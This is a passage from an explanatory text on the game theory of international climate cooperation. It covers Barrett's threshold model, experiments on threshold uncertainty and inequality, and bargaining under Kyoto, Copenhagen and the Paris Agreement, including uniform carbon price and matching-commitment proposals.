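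At 30 units each, a country gets 600 − 450 = 150. At 20 units each, the countries cross the threshold and each gets 400 − 200 − X, or 200 − X. Avoiding the threshold is therefore worth it for the group if X is at least 50. The general condition is

X ≥ b²N²/2c − bQ + cQ²/2N²

Now suppose that 19 countries cut 30 units each and the last considers cutting only 1. The total would be 571, so the threshold would be crossed and the last country would get 571 − 0.5 − X, or 570.5 − X. It does better to cut 30 and get 150 only if X is at least 420.5. In general, avoidance is a Nash equilibrium if

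X ≥ b²/2c − bQ/N + cQ²/2N²

In Barrett's example, the countries are in a prisoners' dilemma if X is between 50 and 420.5, and Barrett shows that no self-enforcing treaty can then avoid the threshold. Three countries could still sign a treaty against gradual warming and cut 3 units each, which would raise total world cuts from 20 to 26 units.

If X is above 420.5, the countries face a stag hunt. With X at 500, each country gets 150 if all cut 30 and −480.5 if all cut 1. Both outcomes are equilibria. A country that cut 30 while the rest cut 1 would get −901.

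The gap between 50 and 420.5 exists because the cuts also slow gradual warming. If they did not, b would be zero and both conditions would require X to be at least 450. Raising b to 1 lowers the group's figure by 400 but the single country's by only 29.5, because a country receives a twentieth of what its own cuts are worth to the world. The benefit a country gets from other countries' cuts cannot affect its choice, because it gets that benefit whether or not it defects. This contradicts Barrett's explanation of the gap, which is that a country loses less by defecting when other countries' cuts also slow gradual warming.

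### When the location of the threshold is uncertain

Uncertainty about the size of the loss changes little in this model. If X could be anything from 300 to 700, with every value equally likely, a government that cares only about the average loss will treat it as 500. Cutting too little still takes the world over the threshold for certain. Barrett compares this to the Millennium Bug, a fault that was expected to make computers fail when the year 2000 began. People knew when it would strike but not how much damage it would do.

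Uncertainty about the threshold's location has a much larger effect. Suppose X is 500 and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 550 to 650. To be safe, the countries must cut 650 units, or 32.5 each. If one country then cuts one unit less, the risk of catastrophe rises by only one percentage point. That country's expected loss is 5 from the added risk and 1 from faster gradual warming, while it saves about 32 in costs. With a known threshold, it would have lost 500 from the catastrophe. The 20 countries together lose 120 from the missing unit, but the country that cut less bears only 6 of that. It will therefore cut far less than 32.5, and so will the others. Once their total is well below 550, no country can reduce the risk by itself, and each goes back to cutting 1 unit.

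The table shows how large X must be in three versions of the example.

| Location of the threshold | Avoiding all risk is worth it for the group | Avoiding all risk is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 600 | X ≥ 50 | X ≥ 420.5 |
| Between 590 and 610 | X ≥ 55 | X ≥ 590 |
| Between 550 and 650 | X ≥ 78 | X ≥ 3,150 |

The last column applies the usual test for a Nash equilibrium. Barrett's figures for the two uncertain cases are much higher, 8,703 and 9,923, seemingly because his formula adds up one country's gains and costs over changes in global cuts. On either calculation, uncertainty barely changes what the group should do but makes it much harder to achieve. The table also suggests that coordination can survive a little uncertainty.

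The economist Martin Weitzman argued that even a tiny chance of an unlimited loss could justify spending almost anything to reduce it. Barrett points out that governments willing to spend that much would each act alone, without needing a treaty. In Barrett's own model, where losses are finite, it matters little whether extreme threshold values are very unlikely or only fairly unlikely.

The location of the real climate threshold is very uncertain. Barrett cites work by Johan Rockström and colleagues, who put the critical level of carbon dioxide for the large polar ice sheets somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million. Governments can agree on a limit such as 1.5 or 2 degrees of warming, but agreeing on it does not make damage rise abruptly at that point. Barrett jokes that a Doomsday Machine would solve the problem if it were certain to go off at a stated concentration.

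### Known and uncertain thresholds in the laboratory

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested a simpler version of the game, which Barrett describes. Six players received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, without communicating with the others. If the fund reached €120, the players kept what they had left. If not, each had a 90 percent chance of losing it all. If everyone gave €2 every round, each player would keep €20, while if no one gave anything, each would keep €4 on average. Only five of the ten groups reached the target.

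Barrett blames the rule against communication, and argues that players who could write a treaty would have succeeded. Suppose all six sign and one then withdraws. The other five could limit their combined contribution to €84, leaving the outsider to choose between paying the missing €36 and probably losing everything. Either way it would expect to end up with €4, and it would have €20 inside the treaty, so it would not leave. This argument assumes that the five can commit to stopping at €84. If the outsider thinks they would pay the rest to save their own money, the threat will not deter it from leaving.

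In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each player started with €31 and could contribute up to ten chips costing 10 cents each and ten more costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group 5 cents. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15. Players communicated before contributing by proposing a group total and pledging an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

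When the threshold was known to be 150 chips and everyone gave 15, each player ended with €32.50. A player who gave nothing while the others gave 15 would get €22.75. In other groups, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. To be certain of reaching it, every player had to give 20 chips, which left each with €30. But if the others gave 20, a player who gave only the ten cheap chips could expect €38.

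| What players knew | Average proposal for the group | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only (loss of €10–€20) | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only (threshold of 100–200) | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe, and the other two failed because one player in each gave far less than promised. With an uncertain threshold, catastrophe was certain in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80 percent likely in the other four, which also failed to avoid it once a spinning wheel set the actual threshold.

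When players knew the threshold, 98 percent gave at least what they had pledged. Most players who did not know it gave less than they had pledged, and many had made their proposals to encourage others to contribute. They still gave more than the zero that theory predicts, often contributing their ten cheap chips, but the groups' average contributions were below 100 and did nothing to reduce the risk.

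### Testing the dividing line

The theory also predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2014) tested this prediction with 500 students, using the same chips and the same €15 loss. Contributing an expensive chip cost a player €1 and returned 5 cents, for a net cost of 95 cents. If the possible thresholds span R chips, withholding one chip raises the risk of losing €15 by 1/R. A player should therefore keep contributing if the added expected loss, €15/R, is at least €0.95, so R can be at most 15.8.

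| Threshold | Expected loss from withholding one chip | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six groups in the second row that were not completely safe still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. With a range of 140–160, just beyond the predicted line, every group lost. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those from 2012 exactly, so they may come from the same groups. The new evidence, in the three middle rows, fits the prediction well.

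### Early warnings

Climate scientists hope to detect signs that a threshold is near, such as a system recovering more slowly from disturbances. If these signs narrowed the uncertainty about the threshold enough, the prisoners' dilemma that governments were already playing might turn into a coordination game.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* with 240 people from a university in Western Australia. Groups of six played ten rounds of a game like Milinski's, but could make proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds. Some knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and halfway through the game some of these received a surprise warning that narrowed the range.

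| Information about the threshold | Average group contribution | Groups that gave at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% | 90% |
| $0–$240 throughout | $101 | 30% | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 | $109 | 40% | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 | $124 | 70% | 61% |

The narrower warning significantly raised contributions in the second half, but with only ten groups per treatment, its effect on the success rate could have been due to chance. Few groups gave enough to remove all risk. In the last row, that would have taken an average of $22 a player, only $2 more than an equal share of $120, yet 80 percent of the groups gave less.

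Uncertainty was less harmful here than in the chip experiments, where it left almost no chance of success. Players could see after each round whether others were keeping their word. The range of possible thresholds also started at zero, so every dollar contributed reduced the risk, whereas the first 100 chips in the widest chip treatment did not.

A larger experiment by Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, produced more mixed results in 2026. They recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five, with 25 groups in each of six treatments. Each player had 40 tokens, and if a group missed the threshold, its members lost 90 percent of what they had left.

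With a low threshold, uncertainty did not significantly reduce contributions. Every group that knew the threshold was 100 tokens reached it, and 80 percent of groups facing a range of 50–150 also gave at least 100. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that their range was too narrow to have the effect found in earlier repeated games. In their model, a group facing this range does best to give about 119 tokens, while a group of self-interested players gives about 66. Actual contributions were close to 119, so people cooperated more than the prisoners' dilemma would predict. However, a group that gave 100 tokens still had an even chance of missing the actual threshold.

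When the threshold was high, groups often missed it even if they knew exactly where it was. Only 64 percent reached a known threshold of 150, and 28 percent gave at least 150 when they knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200. Full cooperation was still an equilibrium at 150, but players gained less from it than at 100 and had to trust each other more. At 150, a player who gives an equal share keeps 10 tokens if the group succeeds and 1 if it fails, while a player who gives nothing to a failing group keeps 4. If players had to decide at the start, they should contribute only if they thought success at least 33 percent likely, compared with 11 percent for a threshold of 100.

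The last two treatments began with a range of 50–150. Halfway through, players learned that the threshold was higher than expected, either 135–165 or 145–155. Their contributions rose sharply, but only 28 and 36 percent of the groups reached 150. These shares were not significantly higher than among groups that had faced a range of 100–200 from the start. A warning that the danger is closer than expected also leaves less time to respond.

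### Bargaining over who pays

In most of these games, the players were identical and could easily settle on equal shares. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, made the players unequal while keeping the threshold known. They adapted Milinski's game for 240 students in groups of six, again with a target of €120, but reduced the chance of losing everything to 50 percent. In half of the groups, the computer made three players pay €4 in each of the first three rounds and the other three pay nothing, which left the poor players with €28 and the rich with €40. This resembles how some countries grew rich while using up more of the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions.

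If nobody paid any more, a rich player could expect €20 and a poor one €14. If everyone paid €2 in each of the seven remaining rounds, the group would reach its target, but the rich would end with €26 and the poor with €14, so the poor would gain nothing. Reaching the target would leave each pair of one rich and one poor player with €40 in total, compared with an expected €34 if nobody paid any more, so each pair was in effect bargaining over €6. Nash's solution would split this equally, leaving the rich player with €23 and the poor one with €17.

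| | Groups that succeeded without pledges | Groups that succeeded with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Successful unequal groups gave the poor more than Nash's solution would. Rich and poor players each paid about €20 over the whole game and so ended with about €20. The poor received nearly all of the €6, while the rich got about what they could have expected from gambling, but without the risk. An equal outcome seems to have served as a focal point. In the groups that failed, the poor paid €18.17 on average and the rich only €12.83.

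In their first free move, rich players gave €3.17 on average in groups that later succeeded and €2.06 in groups that failed. Opinions about fairness followed self-interest, with 90 percent of poor players but only 62 percent of rich players agreeing that the rich should contribute more from then on. Tavoni and colleagues think pledges helped by letting the rich signal early that they would pay more. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) also found that communication improved results, even in culturally mixed groups, although it had no effect on committed free riders.

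With ten groups in each treatment, the difference between five successes and two could easily be due to chance. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, provide stronger evidence from more than 1,600 participants. In one of their games, two players have 48 units between them each round, and each earns 20 if they contribute at least 24 in total. If both start with 24, it seems fair by almost any standard for each to contribute 12. If one has 36 and the other 12, equal contributions would take everything the poorer player has. Contributing equal percentages would mean 18 from the richer player and 6 from the poorer. Equal final payoffs would require the richer player to contribute all 24, which is more than the 20 it would earn.

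Unequal starting amounts reduced the players' total payoff in these threshold games. In games where the reward rose steadily with contributions, inequality could increase the total payoff if the more productive player also had more to give. A known threshold sets the total that players must contribute but leaves each player's share open, and Wang and colleagues suggest that unequal players may disagree about which equilibrium is fairest.

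Countries also differ in how much the others need them. *Climate thresholds and heterogeneous regions* (Emmerling, Kornek and colleagues, 2020) studies this with two computer models of the world economy. The simpler model has 11 regions and a threshold at 2.5°C of warming. If any of eight regions left the agreement, the rest would stop trying to stay below the threshold and would cross it. That prospect keeps six regions in the agreement that would otherwise leave, including Europe, the United States and India. China and the Middle East would leave anyway, because staying below 2.5°C would cost them more than it was worth. Russia or Japan could free ride without causing the catastrophe, because the remaining regions would make the extra cuts themselves.

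Barrett's countries are identical, so they all have the same reason to stay in the agreement, but these regions would need side payments. Emmerling and colleagues found that payments could keep all 11 regions in if crossing the threshold cost a few percent of world output. The scope for agreement was smaller in their second model, where changing energy systems quickly is expensive. Uncertainty about the threshold also reduced the scope for agreement. Bargaining and coordination are hard to separate here because the better equilibrium exists only once the regions agree on who pays whom.

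### From players to governments

The experiments are good evidence of how people respond to given payoffs. Participants played for real money, and the chip experiments changed only what players knew about the threshold or the loss. The participants were not all students, and the 750 people recruited online were about 40 years old on average. But no experiment can show whether governments face payoffs like these. Hurlstone and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to match the thresholds and endowments in their game to real ones.

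One large difference between the experiment and real climate thresholds is timing. Players who missed the threshold lost their money within the hour. Barrett cites an estimate that losing the Greenland ice sheet would raise sea level by 2 to 7 metres over 300 to more than 1,000 years. In the example with 20 countries, avoidance is an equilibrium only if the present value of the loss, X, is at least 420.5. If the loss came all at once a century from now and governments discounted it at 3 percent a year, it would have to be about 8,100 when it occurred. A known threshold can therefore fail to deter countries, even if crossing it would be catastrophic, because the damage is too far in the future.

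Players in most of the experiments also stood to lose the same amount, or the same share of what they had left. Tavoni and colleagues warn that real countries differ in their exposure to climate damage and their ability to adapt, and that much of the damage will come gradually. A country that expects to lose little has a small X, so it may face a prisoners' dilemma even when its neighbours face a coordination game.

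A student could also decide alone and keep a promise a few minutes later, while a government has to win support at home and its successors may have to carry out most of the cuts. But governments can change the game in ways that most of these players could not, by paying reluctant countries, restricting trade with outsiders or setting equipment standards, as they did for ozone and oil tankers. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend trade restrictions and technology standards because neither depends on knowing where the climate threshold lies.

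## Kyoto and Copenhagen: bargaining over national emission limits

Even if governments knew how much carbon dioxide the atmosphere could safely hold, they would still have to divide that amount among themselves. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave each developed country its own emission limit. Each government had an incentive to demand a looser limit, because it would save money at home while the whole world shared the extra warming. In Copenhagen in 2009, governments tried and failed to agree on limits that would cover more of the world's emissions.

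### How countries got their numbers

In 1995, the parties to the UN climate convention decided that only developed countries, including Russia and eastern Europe, would take on new limits. Before the Kyoto conference, the European Union wanted all of them to cut emissions to 15 percent below 1990 levels by 2010, while the United States offered only to return to 1990 levels by 2008–2012. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–11 December 1997* (1997) describes a week and a half of intense talks in Kyoto, ending with a session that ran through the last night into the next day.

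The chairman, Raúl Estrada, had proposed sorting countries into five groups with different targets. According to India Environment Portal's *High anxiety*, the EU insisted that it, the United States and Japan make comparable cuts because they were economic competitors. Oil & Gas Journal's *Kyoto conference yields treaty U.S. Congress likely to reject* lists Estrada's figures for all three.

| | Estrada's proposal (2006–2010) | Final limit (2008–2012) |
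|---|---|---|
| European Union | 8% below 1990 | 8% below 1990 |
| United States | 5% below | 7% below |
| Japan | 4.5% below | 6% below |
| Canada | – | 6% below |
| Russia, Ukraine, New Zealand | – | 1990 level |
| Australia | – | 8% above |

In the Nash demand game, the players divide a fixed total, but at Kyoto the total was open, so a country could get a looser limit without anyone else accepting a tighter one. The protocol's collective goal, a cut of at least 5 percent, was roughly what the national limits added up to. Governments also bargained over the rules for meeting these limits. Under the protocol, for example, forests planted since 1990 count towards a country's target.

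The EU divided its joint 8 percent cut among its members in June 1998. Their targets ranged from a 28 percent cut for Luxembourg to a 27 percent increase for Portugal. Critics saw a double standard, since the EU had opposed such large differences between countries outside the EU. But EU members already shared institutions and had many other dealings with one another, which made it easier to agree on unequal targets.

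Russia's limit had no depth, because its emissions had fallen by about a third since 1990 as its economy shrank. It could comply without doing anything and sell its unused allowance to other countries. Russia later gained a strong bargaining position because the protocol could enter into force only once the developed countries that had ratified it accounted for 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions. *Political History of the Kyoto Protocol* (2003) put the share at 43.9 percent after the United States had refused to ratify. Of the remaining countries, only Russia had emitted enough to close the gap. It ratified in 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

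### Refusing, leaving and sitting out

In July 1997, five months before Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that set limits for developed countries but not for developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The protocol set limits only for developed countries. According to a US diplomatic cable published by the National Security Archive, it did not even have an explicit provision for developing countries to take on binding limits voluntarily. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001.

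Canada ratified the protocol, but its emissions kept growing and were about 17 percent above the 1990 level by 2009. The protocol allowed countries to withdraw, and in December 2011 the Canadian government announced that it would, saying that meeting its target would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Japan met its target for 2008–2012 but refused to accept one for the second period, 2013–2020, because the protocol covered only about a quarter of world emissions, according to its government. The amendment setting the second-period targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

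The protocol had no rule that could have stopped any of this. Article 18 requires an amendment for any compliance procedure with binding consequences, and the parties never adopted one. In 2001 they did agree that a country that exceeded its limit would have to make up the excess in the next period, plus a 30 percent penalty. A country that emitted 10 million tonnes too much would then owe 13 million tonnes, but it could ask for 13 million more when negotiating its next limit. It could also refuse a new limit or leave the protocol.

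The 36 countries that took full part in the first period all formally complied, nine of them by using allowances or credits from abroad. This fits Fearon's selection effect, since the limits were mostly modest and the countries with the strongest reasons to break them were no longer taking part.

Short commitment periods also discouraged investment in renewable energy, a problem that *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) analyzes. A country that has already invested can limit its emissions cheaply, so in the next round of bargaining the others can push it to accept a tighter limit. A country that has invested little can delay the talks until it gets a looser one. Governments that foresee this invest less. In Harstad's model, the lost investment can leave everyone worse off than having no agreement. Longer periods reduce the problem, but nobody knows what the right limits will be several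 decades ahead.

### What blocked agreement in Copenhagen

Governments had set the Copenhagen conference in December 2009 as their deadline for agreeing on what should follow Kyoto's first period. The United States would not accept legally binding limits unless China and other large developing countries did too. China and India refused such limits, argued that rich countries had caused most of the problem, and wanted those countries to remain bound by Kyoto. Japan and others no longer wanted a treaty that left out the two largest emitters. Governments also disagreed about money for poorer countries and whether outsiders could check what China did.

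At Copenhagen, even setting a collective goal led to a dispute over how to divide the cuts. Leaders discussed halving world emissions by 2050, with developed countries cutting theirs by 80 percent. If developed and developing countries each emitted 50 units, developed countries would be left with 10 and developing countries with 40. Developing countries would therefore have to cut their emissions by a fifth, although they have most of the world's people and their economies are growing faster. China opposed both targets, and neither made it into the final text.

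The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the main points of the Copenhagen Accord. It set a goal of keeping warming below 2 degrees, promised developing countries $100 billion a year by 2020, and let each government set its own target. Several governments, including those of Bolivia, Venezuela and Sudan, objected. Because the conference worked by consensus, it could only "take note" of the accord.

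### Free-riding or conflict at home

Barrett and the Yale economist William Nordhaus see free-riding as the underlying problem. Each country pays the full cost of its cuts but receives only a small part of the benefit, so it would rather other countries made the cuts. Barrett and Dannenberg write that an agreement on emission limits "leaves the prisoners' dilemma unchanged". Nordhaus concludes from other treaties that an agreement tends to be stable only if it penalizes free-riders.

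A standard result that Harstad reviews shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose, as in Barrett's example but without the threshold, that each unit of emissions cut is worth 1 to every country and that cutting q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, while each member of a treaty with m members cuts m. In a treaty of four, the members cut 16 units together, and each gets 16 − 8 = 8 from these cuts. If one leaves, the other three cut 9 and the leaver cuts 1, so the leaver gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 and is better off outside the treaty. In a treaty of three, a member gets 4.5 whether it stays or leaves. At most three countries will join, however many there are.

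Kyoto's history fits this diagnosis well. The largest emitter among the developed countries stayed out, Canada saved a great deal of money by leaving and faced no penalty, and many of the countries that remained could easily meet their limits.

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue that scholars accepted the free-riding diagnosis on weak evidence. If the theory were right, they reasoned, governments would act when others acted, stop when others defected, and do little without a treaty that controls free-riding. They reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with policymakers, and found support for neither the conditional behavior nor the need for a treaty. Governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did. Aklin and Mildenberger think that conflict between winners and losers, largely inside each country, explains these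 policies better. A coal company and its workers may lose a great deal from a carbon tax while a wind turbine maker gains, and the government's policy depends on which side has more political power.

After the United States rejected Kyoto in 2001, the remaining parties finished the protocol's rules that November, the EU, Japan and Canada ratified it in 2002, and the EU opened a carbon market in 2005. If governments had been cutting emissions only on condition that the United States did, the protocol should have collapsed. Japan's later refusal of a second target, however, suggests that its cuts did depend on those of other countries, if the reason it gave was sincere.

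Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, replied that standard models of free-riding imply neither of the two patterns, so the absence of those patterns is not evidence for or against the theory. In the emissions game from Wood, for example, a state that expects the other to emit E does best to emit (30 − E)/2. If the other state abandons a limit of 6 and emits 12, the best response falls from 12 to 9. A purely selfish state should cut more when its partner defects, because each unit of pollution then does more damage. It should also make some cuts without any treaty, as both states do in that game's equilibrium.

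This reply is right about one-off games but less convincing about treaties that depend on retaliation, such as those in Fearon's model, where other states stop complying once one cheats. Europe's conduct after 2001 is good evidence that fear of retaliation was not what kept the Kyoto Protocol in place. It cannot show whether Europe would have cut emissions more if the United States had also been bound, and the free-riding claim is about that shortfall. Aklin and Mildenberger stood by their original position in their answer, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023).

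Later research has not settled whether American pledges lead other countries to make their own. *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* calculates that the rest of the world has pledged between 2.5 and 10.8 tonnes of cuts for every tonne pledged by the United States. But this ratio compares totals, and the rest of the world emits far more than the United States, so it does not show that American pledges caused the others.

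The two diagnoses can both be true, and the Senate's resolution reflected both. Its first condition concerned what other countries would do, while its second would have ruled out a costly treaty even if every other country had joined. The British Academy's *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* connects the two diagnoses by noting that the costs of action are concentrated among fossil fuel producers, who lobby against policy or pass the costs on to consumers. Suppose a phase-out costs a country 4 and is worth 5 to it, so the country would gain from acting alone. If the government counts the producers' losses twice and they bear 3 of the 4, it sees a cost of 7 and behaves like a free-rider. Penalties from abroad might persuade it to act, but so might compensation for coal regions or a stronger renewable energy industry. Where the national benefit is smaller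 than the cost, as it probably is for deep cuts in most countries, overcoming domestic opposition would not be enough.

### One number instead of many

Weitzman proposed in 2014 that governments stop negotiating separate emission limits and instead negotiate a single minimum carbon price that would apply to every country. David MacKay, Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft made a similar case in 2015 under the slogan "I will if you will". Each government could reach the price through a tax or a permit market, and would keep the revenue.

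Suppose three countries can each cut q units of emissions at a cost of q²/2. A unit cut anywhere is worth 2 to country A, 3 to B and 4 to C. Their combined net benefit is highest if each cuts 9 units. The last unit then costs each country 9, so a carbon price of 9 in all three countries would produce these cuts.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut without an agreement | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gain from lowering only its own cut from 9 to 8 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
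| Gain from lowering everyone's cut from 9 to 8 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Preferred common price | 6 | 9 | 12 |

If the countries negotiate separate quotas, each wants a smaller one for itself. Even country C, which suffers most from climate change, would gain 4.5 from a smaller quota, because it would save 8.5 in costs and lose only 4 in benefits. If they negotiate a common price, C would lose by asking for a lower one, because the other two would also cut less. The countries would still disagree, but about how much everyone should do. In a majority vote, A and B would defeat any price above 9, and B and C would defeat any price below 9.

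A common price could also serve as a focal point because it is a single number that is the same for every country, whereas a list of quotas for 190 countries gives each one room to argue for special treatment. An equal percentage cut is also a single number, but it requires a base year, and the choice of 1990 favored Russia, whose emissions had fallen sharply since then.

### Testing a common commitment

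Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, tested the idea with 500 people in Munich. They gave players in groups of four different amounts of money and different benefits from a joint project. Each unit invested in the project returned less than one unit to the investor, so a selfish player would invest nothing, but all four gained if all invested. Players first decided whether to negotiate. Those who chose to negotiate made proposals for three minutes and could then commit to an agreement. Everyone played five rounds, with new partners each time.

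The negotiations took three forms. In the first, which resembled the Paris Agreement of 2015, players made commitments only for themselves. In the second, which resembled the attempt in Kyoto, they had to agree unanimously on how much each player would invest. In the third, each player proposed a minimum investment for all, and the lowest proposal bound everyone who took part. A player then has no reason to propose less than the common minimum it wants, because its proposal matters only if it is the lowest, in which case raising it raises everyone's investment.

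The table gives average investments as a share of what would have been best for the group. Participation rates are for the games with enforcement.

| Players negotiated | Took part | Invested, with enforcement | Invested, without enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own investment | 83% | 45% | 34% |
| A separate investment for each | 88% | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for all | 82% | 83% | 52% |

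Negotiations over separate investments reached agreement only 43 percent of the time. When they succeeded, the players committed to 87 percent of the best level, close to the 89 percent among those who negotiated a common minimum. So the difficulty was in agreeing on each player's investment at all. Few players seem to have been short of time, since most said afterwards that they had not needed more.

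The two designs differ in more than the number of figures negotiated, however, because one player could veto a list, whereas the lowest-proposal rule always produced an agreement. A further experiment provides some evidence on this, using identical players for whom equal shares were an obvious focal point. Investment was about the same under both designs, at 58 percent with a list and 57 percent with a common minimum. Schmidt and Ockenfels conclude that lists had done badly mainly because they lacked a focal point. But compared with the first experiment, investment rose only 10 percentage points with a list and fell 26 with a common minimum, so most of the gap closed because the minimum did worse. Somewhat lower participation may explain part of that fall.

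*A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* (Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt, 2022) tested two negotiating designs with 120 students, who represented nine countries and the EU at six one-day conferences in Germany and Switzerland. At each conference, one committee negotiated a global goal and let countries set their own cuts, while the other negotiated a uniform carbon price. Committees with a uniform price cut emissions by about 20 percent, averaged across 2030, 2040 and 2050, compared with about 5 percent in the others. With only six pairs of committees, the difference was statistically significant only for 2050. In 2030, emissions rose by about 8 percent under both designs.

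Hofmann and colleagues had expected the carbon price to deter countries, but 93 percent supported it, compared with 80 percent for the agreements with national cuts. Delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia, both fossil fuel exporters, offered their votes in return for a lower price, often successfully. The organizers had also told the price committees that a border tax would accompany the carbon price. This gave exporters a reason to join that was absent in the other committees, and it may partly explain the higher support.

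### Transfers and enforcement

In the three-country example, A gets 16 without an agreement and 13.5 with a common price of 9, so it would vote against that price and might not join. B and C together gain 57.5 and could easily pay A the 2.5 it needs. But A can ask for far more, and B and C would each like the other to pay, so the countries end up bargaining over money instead of quotas.

The lowest-proposal rule avoids this but produces a less ambitious agreement. A proposes 6, and all three do better than they would without an agreement. But A would do even better by staying out. If B and C agree on a price of 6 by themselves, A can cut only 2 units and get 26, compared with 18 inside the agreement. Schmidt and Ockenfels acknowledge that the rule also wouldn't suit a treaty open to everyone, because some of the 192 countries will always want a price close to zero. They suggest starting with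 a few large economies, an idea they take from Nordhaus's proposal for a climate club.

In real negotiations, poorer countries would be in A's position if they cared more about growth than about distant damage, or relied heavily on coal. Hofmann and colleagues told their delegates not to discuss compensation, because a later conference would deal with it. Delegates for India and South Africa still objected to paying the same price as rich countries, and hopes of a future Green Fund helped to win them over. A real government would want the money before it agreed. Schmidt and Ockenfels mention that countries could contribute to such a fund in proportion to national income or to past emissions. Either rule would again reduce the talks to one number, but China would owe relatively more under the first and Britain under the second, so they would disagree about which rule was the obvious choice.

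A common price also doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. If all three countries have promised a price of 9 and the other two keep their word, A gains 24.5 by cutting only 2 units, and even C gains 12.5 by cutting only 4. A government could also comply on paper by introducing a carbon tax while lowering other taxes on fuel. In the Munich experiment, when there was no enforcement, players who negotiated a common minimum promised 78 percent of the best level on average and delivered 52 percent. Enforcement raised investment by 31 percentage points under the common minimum, but by only 14 with a list and 11 with individual commitments. A good negotiating rule therefore helps most where governments can also enforce the result.

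Matching commitments are another way to build "I will if you will" into an agreement, and they do not require a common number. In the model of Molina, Akçay and colleagues (2020), in *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements*, two countries first announce how much they will add for each unit that the other cuts. They then choose their unconditional cuts. If country i cuts a<sub>i</sub> unconditionally and has promised to match the other country's cut a<sub>j</sub> at a rate of m<sub>i</sub>, its total cut is

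A<sub>i</sub> = a<sub>i</sub> + m<sub>i</sub>a<sub>j</sub>

Suppose a unit cut anywhere is worth 3 to each of two countries, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. Acting alone, each cuts 3 units. If each has promised to match the other's cuts one for one, an extra unit cut by either country brings a second from the other, so it is worth 6 to the country that makes it. Both then cut 6 units, which is the best joint outcome, and each gets a net benefit of 18 instead of 13.5. Molina and colleagues prove that two countries will choose matching rates that leave both better off, even if their costs and benefits differ. Whether this holds for three or more countries is still an open problem.

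Matching works only if the promises are precise and credible. Once one country has made its cut, the other would save money by not matching it, so the agreement needs a way to hold countries to their matching rates. The EU made a loose offer of this kind before Copenhagen, promising to cut emissions by 30 percent instead of 20 if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It never said exactly what would count as comparable, and it kept its target at 20 percent.

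## The Paris Agreement: voluntary pledges and shallow coordination

After Copenhagen, governments stopped trying to settle one another's emission limits. Under the Paris Agreement of December 2015, each country decides how much it will cut and announces this in a pledge called a "nationally determined contribution". By the time the Paris conference opened, 184 countries had submitted a first version. Nearly every country joined the new agreement, whereas Kyoto's fixed limits had bound only 37 countries.

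In the Nash demand game, players get nothing if their combined demands are too high. The Paris Agreement removed that danger because it accepts any set of pledges. The parties agreed on a common goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. That goal implies a limit on total emissions, but no rule makes the pledges fit within it. Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) calculates an "emissions gap", the amount by which emissions under the pledges would exceed the level consistent with the goal.

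Pledges are not legally binding. Every five years, each government has to submit a new pledge, which should go further than the last, and it reports on its progress in between. Governments can choose the form of their pledges. Harstad (2020) points out in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* that the European Union first offered a 40 percent cut from 1990 levels, while the United States offered 26 to 28 percent from 2005 levels. Several developing countries promised to reduce emissions per unit of national income, which allows total emissions to rise if the economy grows fast enough. Some made their pledges conditional on receiving money.

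### What governments still negotiate

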